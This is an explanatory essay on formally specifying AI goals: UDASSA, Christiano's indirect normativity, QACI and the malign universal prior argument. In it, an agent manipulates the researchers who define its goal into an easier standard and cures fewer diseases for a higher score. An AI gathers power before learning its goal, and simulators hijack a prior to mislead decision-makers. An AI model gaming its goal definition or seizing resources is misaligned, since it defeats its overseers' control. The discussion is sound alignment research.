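
Slepnev still wanted to know whether an updateless agent *could* have goals about its perceptions. Nesov called the hypothetical agent "UDT-AIXI", and the two looked for a good definition but didn't find one.

In an earlier public discussion, one participant proposed putting a universal prior on world programs, keeping only the worlds whose history depends on the agent's strategy, and reading each world's utility from the agent's reward channel. A world may, however, contain several copies of the agent that follow the same strategy but observe different things and receive different rewards. If one copy gets 10 and another gets 0, the world could be worth 10, or 5, or something else. The participant wondered whether the idea of learning from rewards fails in such cases.

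A later attempt used reflective oracles but had a problem with random choices. In one example, an environment asks the agent's policy for an action twice and gives a reward of 1 if the two answers match. Always choosing the first action earns 1, and so does always choosing the second. In ordinary game theory, an agent can mix equally good options without lowering its expected reward, but here flipping a coin for each query earns only 1/2 on average. The natural fix is to choose a complete policy at random once and answer every query from it. But a complete policy may contain an infinite amount of information, and the usual proof that a suitable oracle exists does not cover that case.

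In the discussion with Slepnev, another user offered her own model as an answer. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* begins with an "innate model", a rough description of the universe that already includes the agent. It might describe a computer with sensory registers and leave open what feeds the registers. Each hypothesis H about the universe then gets the weight

2^(−L(H)) × (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)),

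where L(H) is its length in bits, t(H) is how long it stays compatible with the innate model, and t is how long the designer expects that model to hold. A hypothesis that stays compatible for the whole of t keeps 63% of its simplicity weight, and one that breaks away after a tenth of t keeps about 10%.

The utility function can refer to anything in the innate model, including the registers, so this gives an updateless-style agent a goal about perceptions, using labels that the designer supplies. According to the post, the framework is only partly updateless, because the innate model and t build in some knowledge of the actual world. The post also says that if the innate model doesn't allow for the agent's destruction, the agent will face an ontological crisis when it discovers that it is mortal. Slepnev's objection about hijacked inputs still applies to a goal about registers.

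### Caring in proportion to weight

Even if a string captured happiness exactly, the agent would value each copy by the weight of the programs that find it. Two equally happy people could therefore count very differently, and it is unclear whether there is any reason to want this.

Rice's reason is that an infinite total may not change when people lose happiness. If each person in an endless row has one unit of happiness, the total is infinite, and it is still infinite after the first million people lose everything. If person n's happiness is instead given weight 2^(−n), the total is 1, and every loss lowers it.

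Another attraction is the bound that makes the distribution universal. The Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* page applies this bound to rival sampling assumptions. If a rival takes 20 bits to describe, the universal weight is, up to a constant, at least a millionth of the rival's. A factor of a million is acceptable in reasoning if evidence will correct it later, but it is much harder to accept when it determines how much one person counts relative to another.

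Dai, who invented UDASSA, had rejected it by 2007, and his reasons are relevant to goals of Slepnev's kind. The first argument in his *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* concerns the self-selection half of the theory. In it, a mad scientist has uploaded your brain to a computer and will support your family if you win a game. He rolls a fair ten-sided die, and you must guess whether it shows 0. If it does, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

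Across the ten possible rolls there are 100 copies of you, and 91 of them are in the world where the die shows 0. Under self-selection, you should therefore be 91% confident of a 0. Dai would still guess "no", because that answer supports his family in nine of the ten worlds, and the number of copies of him that hear the question doesn't affect what he cares about.

Some commenters defended the 91% as a correct description of what you should expect to see, as long as you remember that the family gets paid once per world and not once per copy. Another pointed out that a program needs extra bits to pick out one of the clones (about 6.5 bits for 91 of them), so under the universal distribution the clones might share a fixed weight and the probability of a 0 would stay at 10%. That reply may resolve this example for UDASSA, but it doesn't answer Dai's practical point that good decisions depend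 on the weight of the outcomes you care about, which can differ from the weight of the observers who make the decision. A target string that describes your own state would make an agent care about the duplicates and ignore the family.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objected to the universal distribution itself. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own distribution, and he could not imagine what would justify choosing one as the objective measure. Computation is also a small part of mathematics. If we can't rule out uncomputable structures, our decisions should give them some weight, but the universal distribution gives them none.

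He had tried a replacement that weights each set by the length of its description in a formal set theory. This covers far more of mathematics but raises the same questions, because someone has to choose the set theory, and some conceivable things still fall outside it, such as a device that decides the truth of every statement about sets.

Finally, Dai argued that an objective measure is unnecessary once we give up the idea of sampling observers. The weights of outcomes can instead express how much a person cares about them, and they may differ from person to person.

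He warned that an AI built on UDASSA would always believe that uncomputable phenomena cannot exist, whatever evidence it saw. The logician Bruno Marchal replied on the mailing list that even a system as simple as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can understand that uncomputable phenomena exist relative to itself. Marchal may be right about what such an AI could prove. Slepnev's agent has a different problem. Its goal is a sum over programs, so it could be convinced that it lived in an uncomputable world and still have no reason to care what happened there, except as far as this affected what some program prints.

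### The choice of machine as a moral choice

If weights only express how much someone cares, a designer can adopt the universal prior's weights as a matter of taste. Carlsmith found this hard to defend as ethics. A person in a room with a long number suffers just as much as one in a room with a short number, and he thought that anyone who cares about suffering should take that into account.

He also thought it was imprudent. Suppose you wake once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and the machine gives Room 1 three times the weight of Room 2. A bet that pays $30 in Room 1 and costs $70 in Room 2 then looks worth 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5. But if you accept it at both wakings, you lose $40 in total.

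How much an agent values people in one room relative to people in the other also depends on the machine. On a machine where Room 2 has the shorter read-out rule, the agent would sacrifice people in Room 1 for people in Room 2.

The same goes for trade-offs between two strings. With a 100-bit interpreter in each direction, the ratio m(A)/m(B) may differ between two machines by a factor of up to 2^200. A predictor can use data to overcome a poor initial choice of machine, but an agent can't learn from observation that its exchange rate between two people is wrong, because the rate is part of its goal.

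Universality also does not rule out machines that heavily favor one place. Given any universal machine, we can build a new one that reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 1, it passes the rest to the old machine. If the bit is 0, it runs one particular physics program and prints whatever it finds at one particular place. The new machine is still universal, but half the weight now goes to whatever that place contains. Somebody could therefore make an agent care about one house above the rest of the universe by choosing the machine, without changing the target string.

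Requiring a simple machine, perhaps one based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language for defining functions, is only a partial defence. It rules out a machine with the house's address built in, since the address would make the machine's definition long. But people can disagree about which of two minimal languages is simpler, and if the chosen language describes one place in 20 fewer bits than another, a life in the first is worth a million lives in the second.

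## Defining a goal through a person's judgment

A designer who chooses a string to stand for happiness has to decide what is worth wanting before switching the agent on. The alternative is to use strings to pick out a person, and make the goal whatever that person would conclude after long thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the idea in the first person: the utility of a world is how good I would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

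An updateless agent can't pursue that line as written, because "I", "judge" and "idealized" have no mathematical definition. Four months after Slepnev's post, Christiano (2012) tried to supply one in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. At Slepnev's request, he also introduced the idea in a short LessWrong post, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*.

The construction has three parts:

- H, a mathematical description of one particular person's brain
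- T, a mathematical description of a computer with unlimited power
- U, the number that comes out when H sits down to work with T

U takes no inputs. Like m(A), it is a fixed number with a long definition, and the agent tries to make it high through logical control.

### From a recording to a person

Nobody can write down H by hand, so Christiano defines it by inference from recorded data, which is the usual use of the universal prior. A commenter on *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a critical reply, described this step as pointing the AI at a long bitstring that a human generated and asking for the program most likely to have generated it under that prior. If the recording is d, a program p that prints d has probability 2^(−|p|) / m(d), so the shortest such program is the most likely one.

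H has to respond to situations that never came up, so a program that only prints the recording is no use. Christiano later described the method, in answer to the forum question *What is paul-boxing?*, as putting a human in a box and taking "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". The model receives what the person saw and heard, and has to return what the person did.

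Invented figures can illustrate how much data this would take. Suppose each recorded answer is 100 bits long. A program that stores the answers in a table takes up 100 bits per answer. A program that models the person's brain takes up 10^12 bits once, plus 20 bits per answer for details it fails to predict. The brain model becomes the shorter program after 1.25 × 10^10 answers, or about 400 years of answering once a second. With less data than that, the "simplest model" of the person is the table, which doesn't predict answers to new questions. This is one reason to record the brain directly, and the discussion of Christiano's post takes H to be the result of a brute-force search for a model that explains neuroimaging data.

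Some people worried that minds are fragile, so that a slightly wrong model would be a badly wrong person. Christiano was sceptical. If a small error in the model leads to bad predictions, he argued, then observations will quickly rule that model out, which makes a person easier to specify. That seems right for errors that show up in the recording. It is less reassuring about behavior in a setting unlike anything recorded, and the rest of the construction depends on one. Simplicity gives some protection. A program that matches the person everywhere except in front of an unlimited computer has to describe the exception, and if the description takes 50 bits the program gets 2^(−50) of the weight. (Christiano had warned in 2011 that other agents might deliberately get programs of their own selected, which is a separate hazard.)

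Another problem is separating the person from the rest of the world. The shortest program behind a brain scan may be one that simulates the whole universe and reads the scanner's memory. That program would contain the person but have no interface for connecting them to a hypothetical computer. The commenter who described the first step listed this separation among its unsolved problems and expected clever tricks to solve it. But isolating a person within a physics program is the detection problem again. If only models with the right inputs and outputs are accepted, the task moves to whoever sets up the box, who can build the boundary physically. In hindsight, Christiano thought that the box had never been necessary and that later approaches had mostly superseded this part of the proposal. He considered the second part more important.

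### Thinking with an unlimited computer

In the second part, H interacts with T, which is easy to specify by comparison. The mathematical definition of a Turing machine with an input tape would be enough, as would a formal specification of Python running with unlimited memory. Nobody has to build T, because it exists only inside the definition of U.

Christiano expected the person to start by making life bearable, perhaps by creating a very pleasant environment to work in and then a community of colleagues. These could be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed by simulating worlds like Earth. The community would then work out what ought to be done, taking as long as it needed. U is the number the process finally outputs.

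Even a careful person could accidentally prevent U from getting a sensible value by running a program on T that never halts, which would hang the terminal. The definition can stop any computation that takes more than, say, a million years. But Christiano wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily large computations eventually, and he thought that a complete safeguard would run into problems of self-reference. A commenter suggested keeping a fixed limit and giving T an instruction that consults a halting oracle, with each call counting as one step. This would make U harder to reason about, though perhaps not by much compared with how hard it already is.

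The objections about psychology look more serious to me than the one about loops.

One commenter argued that the first person has too much to do, since they have to create other people from nothing, organize them into a productive society, and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting throughout. Another commenter feared that unlimited power and no supervision would tempt the person to put the work off indefinitely. This commenter also noted that early choices about the environment could shape all later ones, so the final answer might depend on accidents.

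Christiano pointed out that the person would soon realise that they were hypothetical, since infinitely powerful computers don't exist. This could change what they think about the moral standing of hypothetical people. A commenter added that if egoism is correct, or if human values have a large selfish part, the simulated people may eventually realise this and direct the AI to benefit them instead of the biological humans who built it. The commenter said this threatens indirect approaches in general, because selfish values refer to "me", and "me" is someone else once a copy does the thinking.

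Christiano called the construction an inadequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and wrote on LessWrong that "You wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out". But to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that met a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions. He valued its precision because people can make concrete objections to a goal that is fully written out. He also thought that a civilization under threat of catastrophe should focus on avoiding death and leave whatever philosophy it could to someone with more time.

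### Acting on a number that nobody can compute

No computer could run H and T, so the agent has to act on guesses about U. Christiano thought this could work because people can already make such guesses. We don't know what H would conclude, but we can be fairly sure that H would object to torture. An agent that can do any reasoning we can would know this too, and would avoid anything we suspect is bad according to U.

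A commenter challenged the premise by modifying the definition. The modified version replaces the neuroimaging data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the data but infeasible to reverse, and adds an instruction to recover the data by brute force before searching for H. If the hash is long enough to exclude collisions, the value of U does not change, and we can still say that torture is probably bad according to U. An agent that has only the formal definition, however, couldn't reach that conclusion without breaking the hash, so we can't assume that it can carry out all our reasoning.

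One answer was that the agent can use more than the definition. If it notices that people have good predictive models of one another, it can borrow those models or ask people questions. The objector replied that the agent would have to form a model of humans before it could borrow one, which seemed implausible with the computing power it might have at the start. The objector also found it unclear what the agent could ask, or how anyone could reply, when nobody can translate "torture" into the formal language of the goal.

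I think the objector has shown that the agent needs both a correct definition and evidence linking that definition to the people around it. It must conclude that the data in its goal came from a human brain like the ones it can observe. Christiano's side of the discussion admitted doubts about whether existing models of updateless agents could make this inference about the origin of a mathematical expression. The agent would probably have to treat its surroundings as a draw from a universal distribution, and it wasn't clear that an agent with such a complicated goal would do so.

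Until it makes the link, the agent's only guide is that more resources are usually useful. One participant expected any AI with a correct but very obscure goal to pass through a destructive phase, in which it gathers power and computing hardware before learning that its goal forbids this. Another worried that it might "eat the universe" just to calculate U. A third disagreed, arguing that an agent clever enough to see that controlling our world would raise U would probably also see that it should take control gently. That commenter was more worried that with realistic computing power the agent would do nothing.

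A questioner pointed out that H is a snapshot of one person, and people may change a great deal over the coming centuries. Christiano replied that H only starts the process, since H can simulate the sorts of minds that humans turn into. The questioner answered that most of these simulations never run, because the agent only reasons about them, so U would become increasingly out of date.

### Can the agent influence the people who define its goal?

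Logical control made m(A) usable as a goal, but a commenter under *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* saw that it could also undermine a goal defined through a person's judgment. The agent might use it to make the hypothetical person output a definition that is easy to maximize. On reflection, the commenter thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the person is supposed to output.

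The first reply was that the agent doesn't control a program that doesn't respond to it. The agent's choice can affect what H concludes only if something inside the computation depends on that choice, for instance because H runs a copy of the agent or predicts what it will do. The hypothetical researchers can refuse to do either. The program should take no input and output its result blindly, and it should avoid running this AI internally for the same reason it should avoid running any other dangerous AI. The objector accepted this as a good point.

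But Christiano then said that once the researchers are powerful enough, they *do* let the agent in, because that is how they control it. In his version, the process outputs a number rather than a utility function, and the agent's actions can raise the number only if the process takes those actions into account. He imagined that the simulated people, when deciding how much reward to give, could watch the agent reasoning about them.

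His critic in the thread replied that the agent should control the utility value, because maximizing a value means controlling it, but should not control the researchers while they decide what the value will measure. For example, the researchers might want an agent to cure diseases in our world. If they never model the agent, they define U as the share of diseases cured, and the agent cures as many as it can. If they do model it, they may discover that its policy is to do nothing unless they define U by an easier standard.

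| What the researchers do | How they define U | Value of U | Diseases cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide without modelling the agent | The share of diseases cured | 0.9 | 90% |
| Model the agent and accept its terms | 1 if half the diseases are cured, otherwise 0 | 1 | 50% |

The agent controls only the value in the first row, but in the second it has also controlled the definition, and it gets a higher score with less work.

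Another participant doubted that the researchers would maintain this distinction. It is an optional safety rule, and they may drop it once they understand enough theory to predict the agent safely. They might have good reasons to do so, since people who set a goal for an agent without considering how it will respond can't foresee the consequences. The danger therefore remains, but it depends on a decision by the hypothetical researchers, who have unlimited time to get it right and can begin by ignoring the agent completely. This puts them in a much better position than the objection first suggested.

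One commenter suggested viewing the arrangement as a trade between the agent, which can act in our world but cares only about a computation, and the people in that computation, who care about our world but can't act in it. Ideally, the agent turns our world into a utopia, and the people output a high number in return. The second row of the table shows a bad trade.

Trades can also involve threats. A later post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, announced an argument against Christiano's proposal and reported that Christiano agreed it was serious. It withheld the details because they drew on "basilisks", scenarios in which an AI extorts people who merely think about it, and the forum had banned the subject. One commenter said that blackmail threatens any agent that reasons about logical dependence, so the problem is not specific to indirect goals. Another replied that the people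 inside the goal definition can notice any problem that people notice today, and can stay out of all bargaining until they are ready. On this view, the more likely failure is that the agent itself loses a bargain before it has worked out what its goal is, and effectively abandons that goal.

The critic also questioned whether one number could be enough. Working out human values may require continuing to observe the actual world, which a sealed computation can't do, and a real number may be the wrong kind of thing to express them.

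### Why not read preferences off behavior?

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* argued that Christiano had left out the only part that mattered. It proposed finding out how humans actually make choices, idealizing that procedure by its own standards, and building the result into an AI. It argued that to make an AI friendly to the roundworm *C. elegans*, we would start by working out the worm's decision procedure, and that the human case is not fundamentally different. It also objected that asking simulated researchers to do this work assumes a technology that will probably arrive after the AI. A commenter replied that Christiano's agent only needs probable guesses about the simulation, and that nobody yet had a workable way to solve the problem directly.

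A theorem published six years later explains part of the difficulty with the direct route. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy π, the complete list of what the person would do in each situation:

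p(R) = π.

Observation can at best reveal π. To learn what the person wants, someone has to split π into p and R, and many splits fit equally well. Three of them are absurd:

- The person is perfectly rational, and wants only to do exactly what they do in each situation.
- The person is perfectly *anti*-rational, always picks the worst option by their own lights, and hates doing exactly what they do.
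- The person wants nothing at all, and simply has the habit of acting as π says.

Preferring simpler splits does not rule these out. A program that already contains π needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three, so each has a description length of at most K(π) plus a constant. No split can be much simpler than π, because π can be computed from p and R. The absurd splits are therefore within a constant of the simplest possible. The correct split may well be more complicated, because it must also record which parts of the behavior are mistakes. For example, π is the same whether a person on a diet eats cake out of weak will or just because they want cake.

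This does not directly defeat Christiano's construction. His first step needs only a model of what the person would do, which is π, and the theorem assumes that π is fully known. His second step puts the person in a new situation and takes the answer they give, without splitting π into wants and errors. Relatedly, Christiano said that a definition of a human mind should be used to give an indirect instruction, such as "do whatever it is that people want", rather than to specify values. He thought this was much less fragile.

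But the theorem still applies to whether we should trust that answer. If H thinks for ten thousand years and then outputs a goal that would horrify the person whose brain was scanned, H may have grown wiser, or its values may have drifted in isolation. Both descriptions fit H's behavior, and we can't settle which is right by choosing the simpler one. Treating the final output as what the person values means assuming which of their actions express their values, and Armstrong and Mindermann say we have to add assumptions of this kind from outside. Christiano adds this one when he chooses the environment and the stopping point. It's more plausible than most, because people generally trust conclusions they reach with time, good company and plenty of information.

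### QACI: changing a question in the past

In 2023 Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, of the alignment organisation Orthogonal, published a formal goal called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which avoids separating a person from their surroundings. One computer file contains a question, and a later file contains someone's answer. The goal refers to what the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different. Only the question changes, so the person still has their own room and colleagues.

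To turn this into mathematics, Leake and Persson first need weights for possible worlds. They suggest using a universal quantum Turing machine, which can run any quantum computation, and giving each initial tape a weight that decreases as the number written on it increases. The tape specifies both the starting state and the laws. A state n steps into a world's history gets a weight proportional to 1/(n+1)². If the present is 10^100 steps from the beginning, this reduces its weight by a factor of about 10^200, or 664 bits. If the weight instead halved at every step, the reduction would be 10^100 bits, which no short description could offset.

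They also need a measure of simplicity. The one they suggest adds up 1/(2^|i| (n+1))² over every input i and every number of steps n after which the machine's tape holds x, then rescales the values to sum to 1. For example, a ten-bit input that produces x after three steps contributes 1/(1,024 × 4)² = 2^(−24). Unlike m(x), this measure gives less weight to slow programs, and each extra bit of input divides the weight by four instead of two. Because long inputs and long running times add very little to the sum, a computer could in principle approximate the measure to any precision, which is impossible for m. The full goal remains uncomputable because it also ranges over programs that are guaranteed to halt, and no general method can identify those.

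### Finding the question and replacing it

The central device is a location function, which is a pair of programs, f and g. Program f splits a state of the world into the file and everything else. Program g combines a file and everything else into a state of the world.

In a toy world whose entire state is 11010010, the question might be the file 001, stored in positions five to seven. Then f returns 001 and the remaining bits, 1101 and 0. To change the question to 110, we give g the new file and the same remaining bits, and it returns 11011100. Leake and Persson require that f and g work for every possible file of the same length, so after g inserts 110, f must find 110 there.

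This test rules out an f that has the file written inside it. A version of f that always returns 001 fails, because it would still return 001 after g had inserted something else. But f could also read the first three bits, 110, and flip all of them to get 001, and g can undo the flipping. This pair passes the test, so f and g can "find" the question in bits that have nothing to do with it, much as Putnam found an automaton in a rock. However, the list of which bits to flip is as long as the file. For three bits, the list adds almost nothing to the length of the programs. For a random file of a million bits, it adds about a million bits, while programs that locate the actual file might need only a few hundred or a few thousand. The question file therefore has to be long and hard to compress.

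Each location gets a weight that is higher if

- f and g are simple,
- they run quickly,
- the state in which they find the file has a high weight in the world's history, and
- the altered state shares much of its past with the actual one.

The last condition requires an earlier state that leads to both the actual and the altered state. A deterministic world with a single history has no such state, since each state has only one future, so as the formula stands, such worlds would contribute nothing. In a quantum world with many branches, an earlier state can lead to one branch where the file holds the actual question and another where it holds a different one, and QACI's "what if" is then a claim about what happens in that other branch.

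The weights usually add up to far less than 1, and the total indicates how strongly the file is present in that world. The full goal locates several files: the question, the answer, and two large sets of observations that identify the agent's own situation, one recorded before the question and one after it. Finding each of them separately would mean paying for the same read-out rule several times. Leake and Persson let the searches share a piece of information, such as how to extract the memory of a particular laptop from physics, and count its complexity once. Each search then adds only a date and a range of memory. (They also sign the answers cryptographically and prefer the file nearest in time, partly as a defense against attackers who plant files of their own.)

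### From answers to a score

Once the location function has replaced the question, the formula runs the altered world forward and measures how strongly each possible answer file is present in that world's future. This gives a weight to each possible answer, for any question of the right length.

The agent's goal uses one question, such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to fill the file. The formula treats the answer as a mathematical expression, which must define a score between 0 and 1 for each action the agent could take. The person in the room doesn't have to know the right scores, because their answer can be an expression that nobody could evaluate. The expression receives the world, the location of the question and the shared information as inputs, so the person can use it to pose further questions. Someone who has made progress could answer, in effect, "give these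 notes to another version of me, and use whatever comes back". A short interval can thus become a very long deliberation, which replaces Christiano's unlimited computer.

Leaving out the shared information and the two sets of observations, the goal is

Score(a) = Σ w(α) · ℓ(γ) · P(u) · u(a),

where the sum runs over worlds α, locations γ of the question in each world, and scoring functions u that the answers define. The weight of the world is w(α), the weight of the location is ℓ(γ), and P(u) is the weight of the scoring function, rescaled so that the weights for each location add up to 1.

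The following example, with invented numbers, has two worlds, two location functions and two actions, A and B. World 1 has weight 1/2 and world 2 has weight 1/4. One location function finds the question on the laptop of the person the designers had in mind. The other finds a copy sent to a colleague, so replacing that copy changes what the colleague reads and answers.

| World and location | Weight | Score of A | Score of B |
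|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, laptop | 1/2 × 1/8 = 8/128 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| World 1, colleague's copy | 1/2 × 1/32 = 2/128 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| World 2, laptop | 1/4 × 1/16 = 2/128 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| World 2, colleague's copy | 1/4 × 1/32 = 1/128 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The third row combines two answers. The search finds each with a weight of only 1/1,000, perhaps because the answer file is hard to read in that world. One scores the actions 0.8 and 0.4, the other 0.4 and 0.6. Rescaling gives each answer a weight of 1/2, so the averages are 0.6 and 0.5. Without rescaling, this row would count for 1/500 as much. Leake and Persson rescale so that, once they have found the question in a world, that world doesn't count for less because its answers are hard to find.

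Adding up the rows gives A a score of (7.2 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.1)/128 = 8.9/128, and B a score of (3.2 + 1.4 + 1.0 + 1.0)/128 = 6.6/128. The agent does A, which is what the intended person would want.

If the description of the colleague's copy were two bits shorter, its weight would be sixteen times as large in both worlds, at a factor of four per bit. A would then score 16.4/128 and B would score 42.6/128, so the agent would do B even though nobody's opinion had changed. The read-out rules therefore determine whose judgment counts, whereas in Slepnev's proposal they determined which copies of a string were worth making. The designers can limit the damage by keeping the question file in one place and making sure that anyone likely to receive a copy would give an acceptable answer.

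### What the formula leaves open

Leake and Persson believed that they had filled in most of the critical details, but they marked several choices as provisional. They don't settle how to combine scoring functions from different worlds, and they mention two options. Plain averaging, as in the example, may reward people who write extreme scores to outweigh everyone else. A procedure called Rose bargaining is meant to make threats between scoring functions harder. The quantum Turing machine is a sketch, and they only hope that it gives states like ours a weight that is not exponentially small. They say what an acceptable simplicity measure must do and offer theirs as one way to do it.

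They also considered tying the formula more closely to the agent by locating its code or chosen action in the world as well, but weren't sure this would help with the failures that concerned them. For now they rely on the observations being distinctive enough. These could be a fixed file, or a kind of index that fetches data from the world when the agent looks something up.

As a placeholder for the agent, Leake and Persson posit a program that takes the definition of Score and returns an action with a high expected score. Dai's mathematical intuition had the same role. The hash objection to Christiano's goal also applies here, because the agent can't evaluate the formula and has to guess what a person in another branch would have written. But it can base its guess on a large body of observations, which is more than the bare definition of U provided.

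## Other agents that can influence the prior

A goal that refers to the universal prior refers to every program, and some programs compute worlds that contain agents. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) considers what this means for anyone who defines a person as the simplest program that fits some data. Christiano published it on 15 December 2011, four months before his own attempt at such a definition and eight days before Slepnev's post on the universal prior.

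One hazard is that the best program may compute the whole universe without isolating the person, a problem that his later construction also faced. A more serious hazard is that someone with far more computing power may run a copy of the person's world. This simulator can work out what an experiment on the person will record, and can choose the result by altering the simulated surroundings without the experimenter noticing. Agents elsewhere may also realise that somebody is searching for such a program, and may shape their behaviour so that the search finds them.

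Suppose the shortest program that fits a recording of a person computes the simulators' world and reads the recording from there. The simulated person says what the real one said for as long as the recording lasts. The goal's definition then uses the program to predict what the person would say in front of an unlimited computer, so the simulators determine the prediction.

### How agents in a simple world could reach the prior

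Christiano later argued that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents with their own aims control much of what it predicts. Mark Xu set out the argument in steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The argument relies on the fact that the shortest way to produce something can be indirect. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. Text in quotation marks is exempt, and Python's exec command runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to type exec once, with its letters repeated, and put ordinary Python in the quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs a record made in our universe might simulate a different universe where somebody has a reason to copy that record.

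The prior does not depend on running time, so a very short program can compute a universe long enough for evolution to produce agents with preferences. These agents study their physics and find it simple. They conclude that short programs compute their world, and that their own actions therefore affect the universal prior.

Next, the agents ask which of their actions would change the output of a short read-out rule. Xu's example from our own universe is a program that computes our history and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. This program has little weight in the prior because its read-out rule is long, but other rules are shorter. In Conway's Game of Life, cells that were alive at the start are easier to specify than most others, so the inhabitants might choose to control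 the region around them. They could also use many such places at once.

To decide what to write there, they look for worlds in which someone is about to use the universal prior for an important decision. They copy the data that person has collected, then continue the string in whatever way leads to the decision they want.

One objection is that a program that predicts well for a while and then misleads must be longer than one that just predicts well. Xu replies that the program contains only the physics and a read-out rule, and that the plan to deceive arises within the history it computes.

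### Counting the bits

Xu guesses that a suitable world could take about 16 bytes to specify. Programmers competing to write short code have implemented the Game of Life in six bytes, and Xu allows eight more for a starting pattern in an 8×8 square and two for a rule that reads one cell at intervals. Nobody has shown that such a small pattern can lead to intelligent life, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that explains the data would have plenty of room for such a world.

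That comparison favors the simulators too much, because they also have to copy the right data. It is better to compare their program with the intended one, which computes our world and reads the recording directly. The figures in this table are invented, and each row shows how many bits one factor takes off a program's weight.

| | Intended program | Simulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting state | 400 | 130 |
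| Where to read the output | 600 | 80 |
| One such world in a million tries this | – | 20 |
| Its inhabitants happen to copy our recording | – | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 990 |

The result depends on the last row of costs. If the simulators copied records at random, in proportion to each record's weight in the prior, they would copy ours with probability 2^(−1,000), the weight of the intended program, and could not match that program's weight. But they ignore records that nobody will use for anything important. In the table, this makes them 2^240 times more likely to copy ours, which saves them 240 bits, more than their other costs of 230 bits.

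Xu himself estimates a much smaller saving. He supposes that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save about 30 to 40 bits. With a saving of 40 bits, the simulators' total would be 1,190 bits, and they would lose by a factor of 2^190.

The saving could be larger, because the universal prior doesn't assume that data come from a person or a machine. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, notes that it also allows for observations from inside a star or a random dust cloud. The intended program needs extra bits to distinguish a hard drive on an inhabited planet from such places. Simulators care only about decision-makers, so most of that information doesn't add to the length of their program.

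*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives a strong answer to this. A program could draw directly from whatever distribution over important records the simulators use, without including the simulators. In the table, that program needs the same 760 bits, plus the bits to define "important record". If the definition takes fewer than 230 bits, the direct program outweighs the simulators, and it does no harm because it reads the real recording.

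Michael Cohen had already debated this with Christiano online. His point estimates there came to 96 bits for the simulators' route:

- 18 for suitable agents to arise
- 18 for them to arise before the output begins
- 40 for them to guess how the output works
- 15 for them to decide to copy important records
- 5 for them to go on to mislead the reader

He estimated 30 bits for defining important records directly. On those figures, the direct program has 2^66 times the weight.

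Christiano doubted that an important record could be defined in so few bits without something else being definable in even fewer. A program that searches many worlds for important decisions could instead search for a signal that a civilization had built to be found, such as a pattern in the highest-energy events in its history. Cohen then guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. A gap of that size would still multiply the odds by between 256 and about 33,000, so the answer depends on the exact lengths of two definitions that nobody has written.

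Cohen and Hutter add that if the simulators' explanation were the simplest, we should believe it about our own lives too. Wyeth used to find this kind of reasoning convincing, but now thinks the universal prior gives simulators more weight than we should. The prior treats the reasoner as outside the world, so the reasoner would be surprised to find itself running inside a robot, which makes strange explanations more attractive. He compares the argument to someone reasoning that they were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, and concluding that a thinking being must have created the world. He still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

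Running many simulations may not give the simulators much more influence over the prior. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Dai imagines a civilization that builds a trillion full-scale replicas of our world, with hidden nanobots to change crucial events, and concludes that together they would far outweigh the original. Wyeth told another commenter that a trillion simulations do not get a trillion times the weight of one. For example, if a program has to specify which replica to read, this takes about 40 bits, which divides each replica's weight by 2^40, or about a trillion, and cancels the gain from having a trillion replicas.

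### Could the simulators do it, and would they bother?

The universal prior is uncomputable, but the simulators live in a world that a program computes. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that the simulators therefore can't simulate anyone who uses the prior. At best they can simulate someone who uses a computable substitute, and it isn't clear that influencing the substitute would influence the prior.

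Self-reference makes this worse. If the substitute runs the simulators' own world as one of its programs, the simulators are simulating themselves, and the simulation runs more slowly than their world. By the time it reaches the moment when someone reads their output, that moment has already passed in their world.

One reply was that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose whom to trust, and exploit that guess without simulating the government and the other nine experts. Nostalgebraist had granted that the simulators might use reasoning to predict what would happen, but thought they would then have to forecast a distant future in great detail.

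This objection is weaker against a goal than against a prediction. To write a goal like Christiano's, a designer only has to record some data and write a definition that mentions the prior. Nobody has to compute the prior, so the simulators can watch the whole event in an ordinary simulation. But the agent can't compute the prior either. It will serve the simulators only if it can work out that they have captured its goal and guess what they want.

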